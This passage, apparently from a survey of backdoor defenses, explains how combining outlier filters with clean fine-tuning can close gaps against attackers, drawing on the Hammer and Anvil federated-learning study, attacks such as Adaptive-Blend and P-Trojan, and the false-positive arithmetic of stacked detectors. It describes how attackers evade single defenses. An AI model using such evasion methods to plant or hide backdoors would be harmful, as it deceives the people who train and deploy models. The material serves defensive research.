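A defender can try to combine methods so that evading one makes the backdoor easier for another to catch. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send their changes to a central server. A malicious participant can send any change, and so has more control than an attacker who only poisons data, but the server combines that change with everyone else's.

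Attacks differ in how far the malicious changes are from the honest ones. Filters that reject or limit outliers work well when this distance is large. Fine-tuning on clean data works well when it is small, because the backdoor is then only weakly established. Suppose the filter stops every attack with a distance above 5 and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with a distance below 3. An attacker can still succeed between 3 and 5. If the defender improves fine-tuning until it works up to 5, the two defenses together cover every distance.

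Fenaux and colleagues broke 13 existing defenses with at most four malicious participants out of 20, and sometimes with only one. Some of those defenses already combined several methods, so adding more methods doesn't help unless they stop attacks the others miss. Three new combinations, each with an outlier defense followed by fine-tuning, withstood every attack in the tests. The attackers knew the server's defense and its settings, and saw all the honest participants' changes before sending their own.

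This is some of the best evidence that a backdoor defense can withstand an informed attacker, but the defense's designers also designed the strongest attack. They conjecture, but have not proven, that there is no gap at all. The server also needs some trusted data, such as 2,000 images (4% of the training set) in one setting.

Earlier cases suggest that combining defenses could help elsewhere too. Adaptive-Blend got past SPECTRE's filter but not fine-tuning with FST, and P-Trojan survived fine-tuning but not a detector that examines activations. But neither attacker had tried to evade both defenses at once. An attacker who controls training can add a penalty for each known defense, so a combination helps most when the penalties conflict. Fenaux and colleagues' two kinds of defense are meant to create such a conflict.

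Combinations also have costs for the defender. If five detectors each wrongly flag 5% of clean models and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will flag

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

of clean models. Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce this to about 2%, but an attacker would then be safe after evading four of the five.
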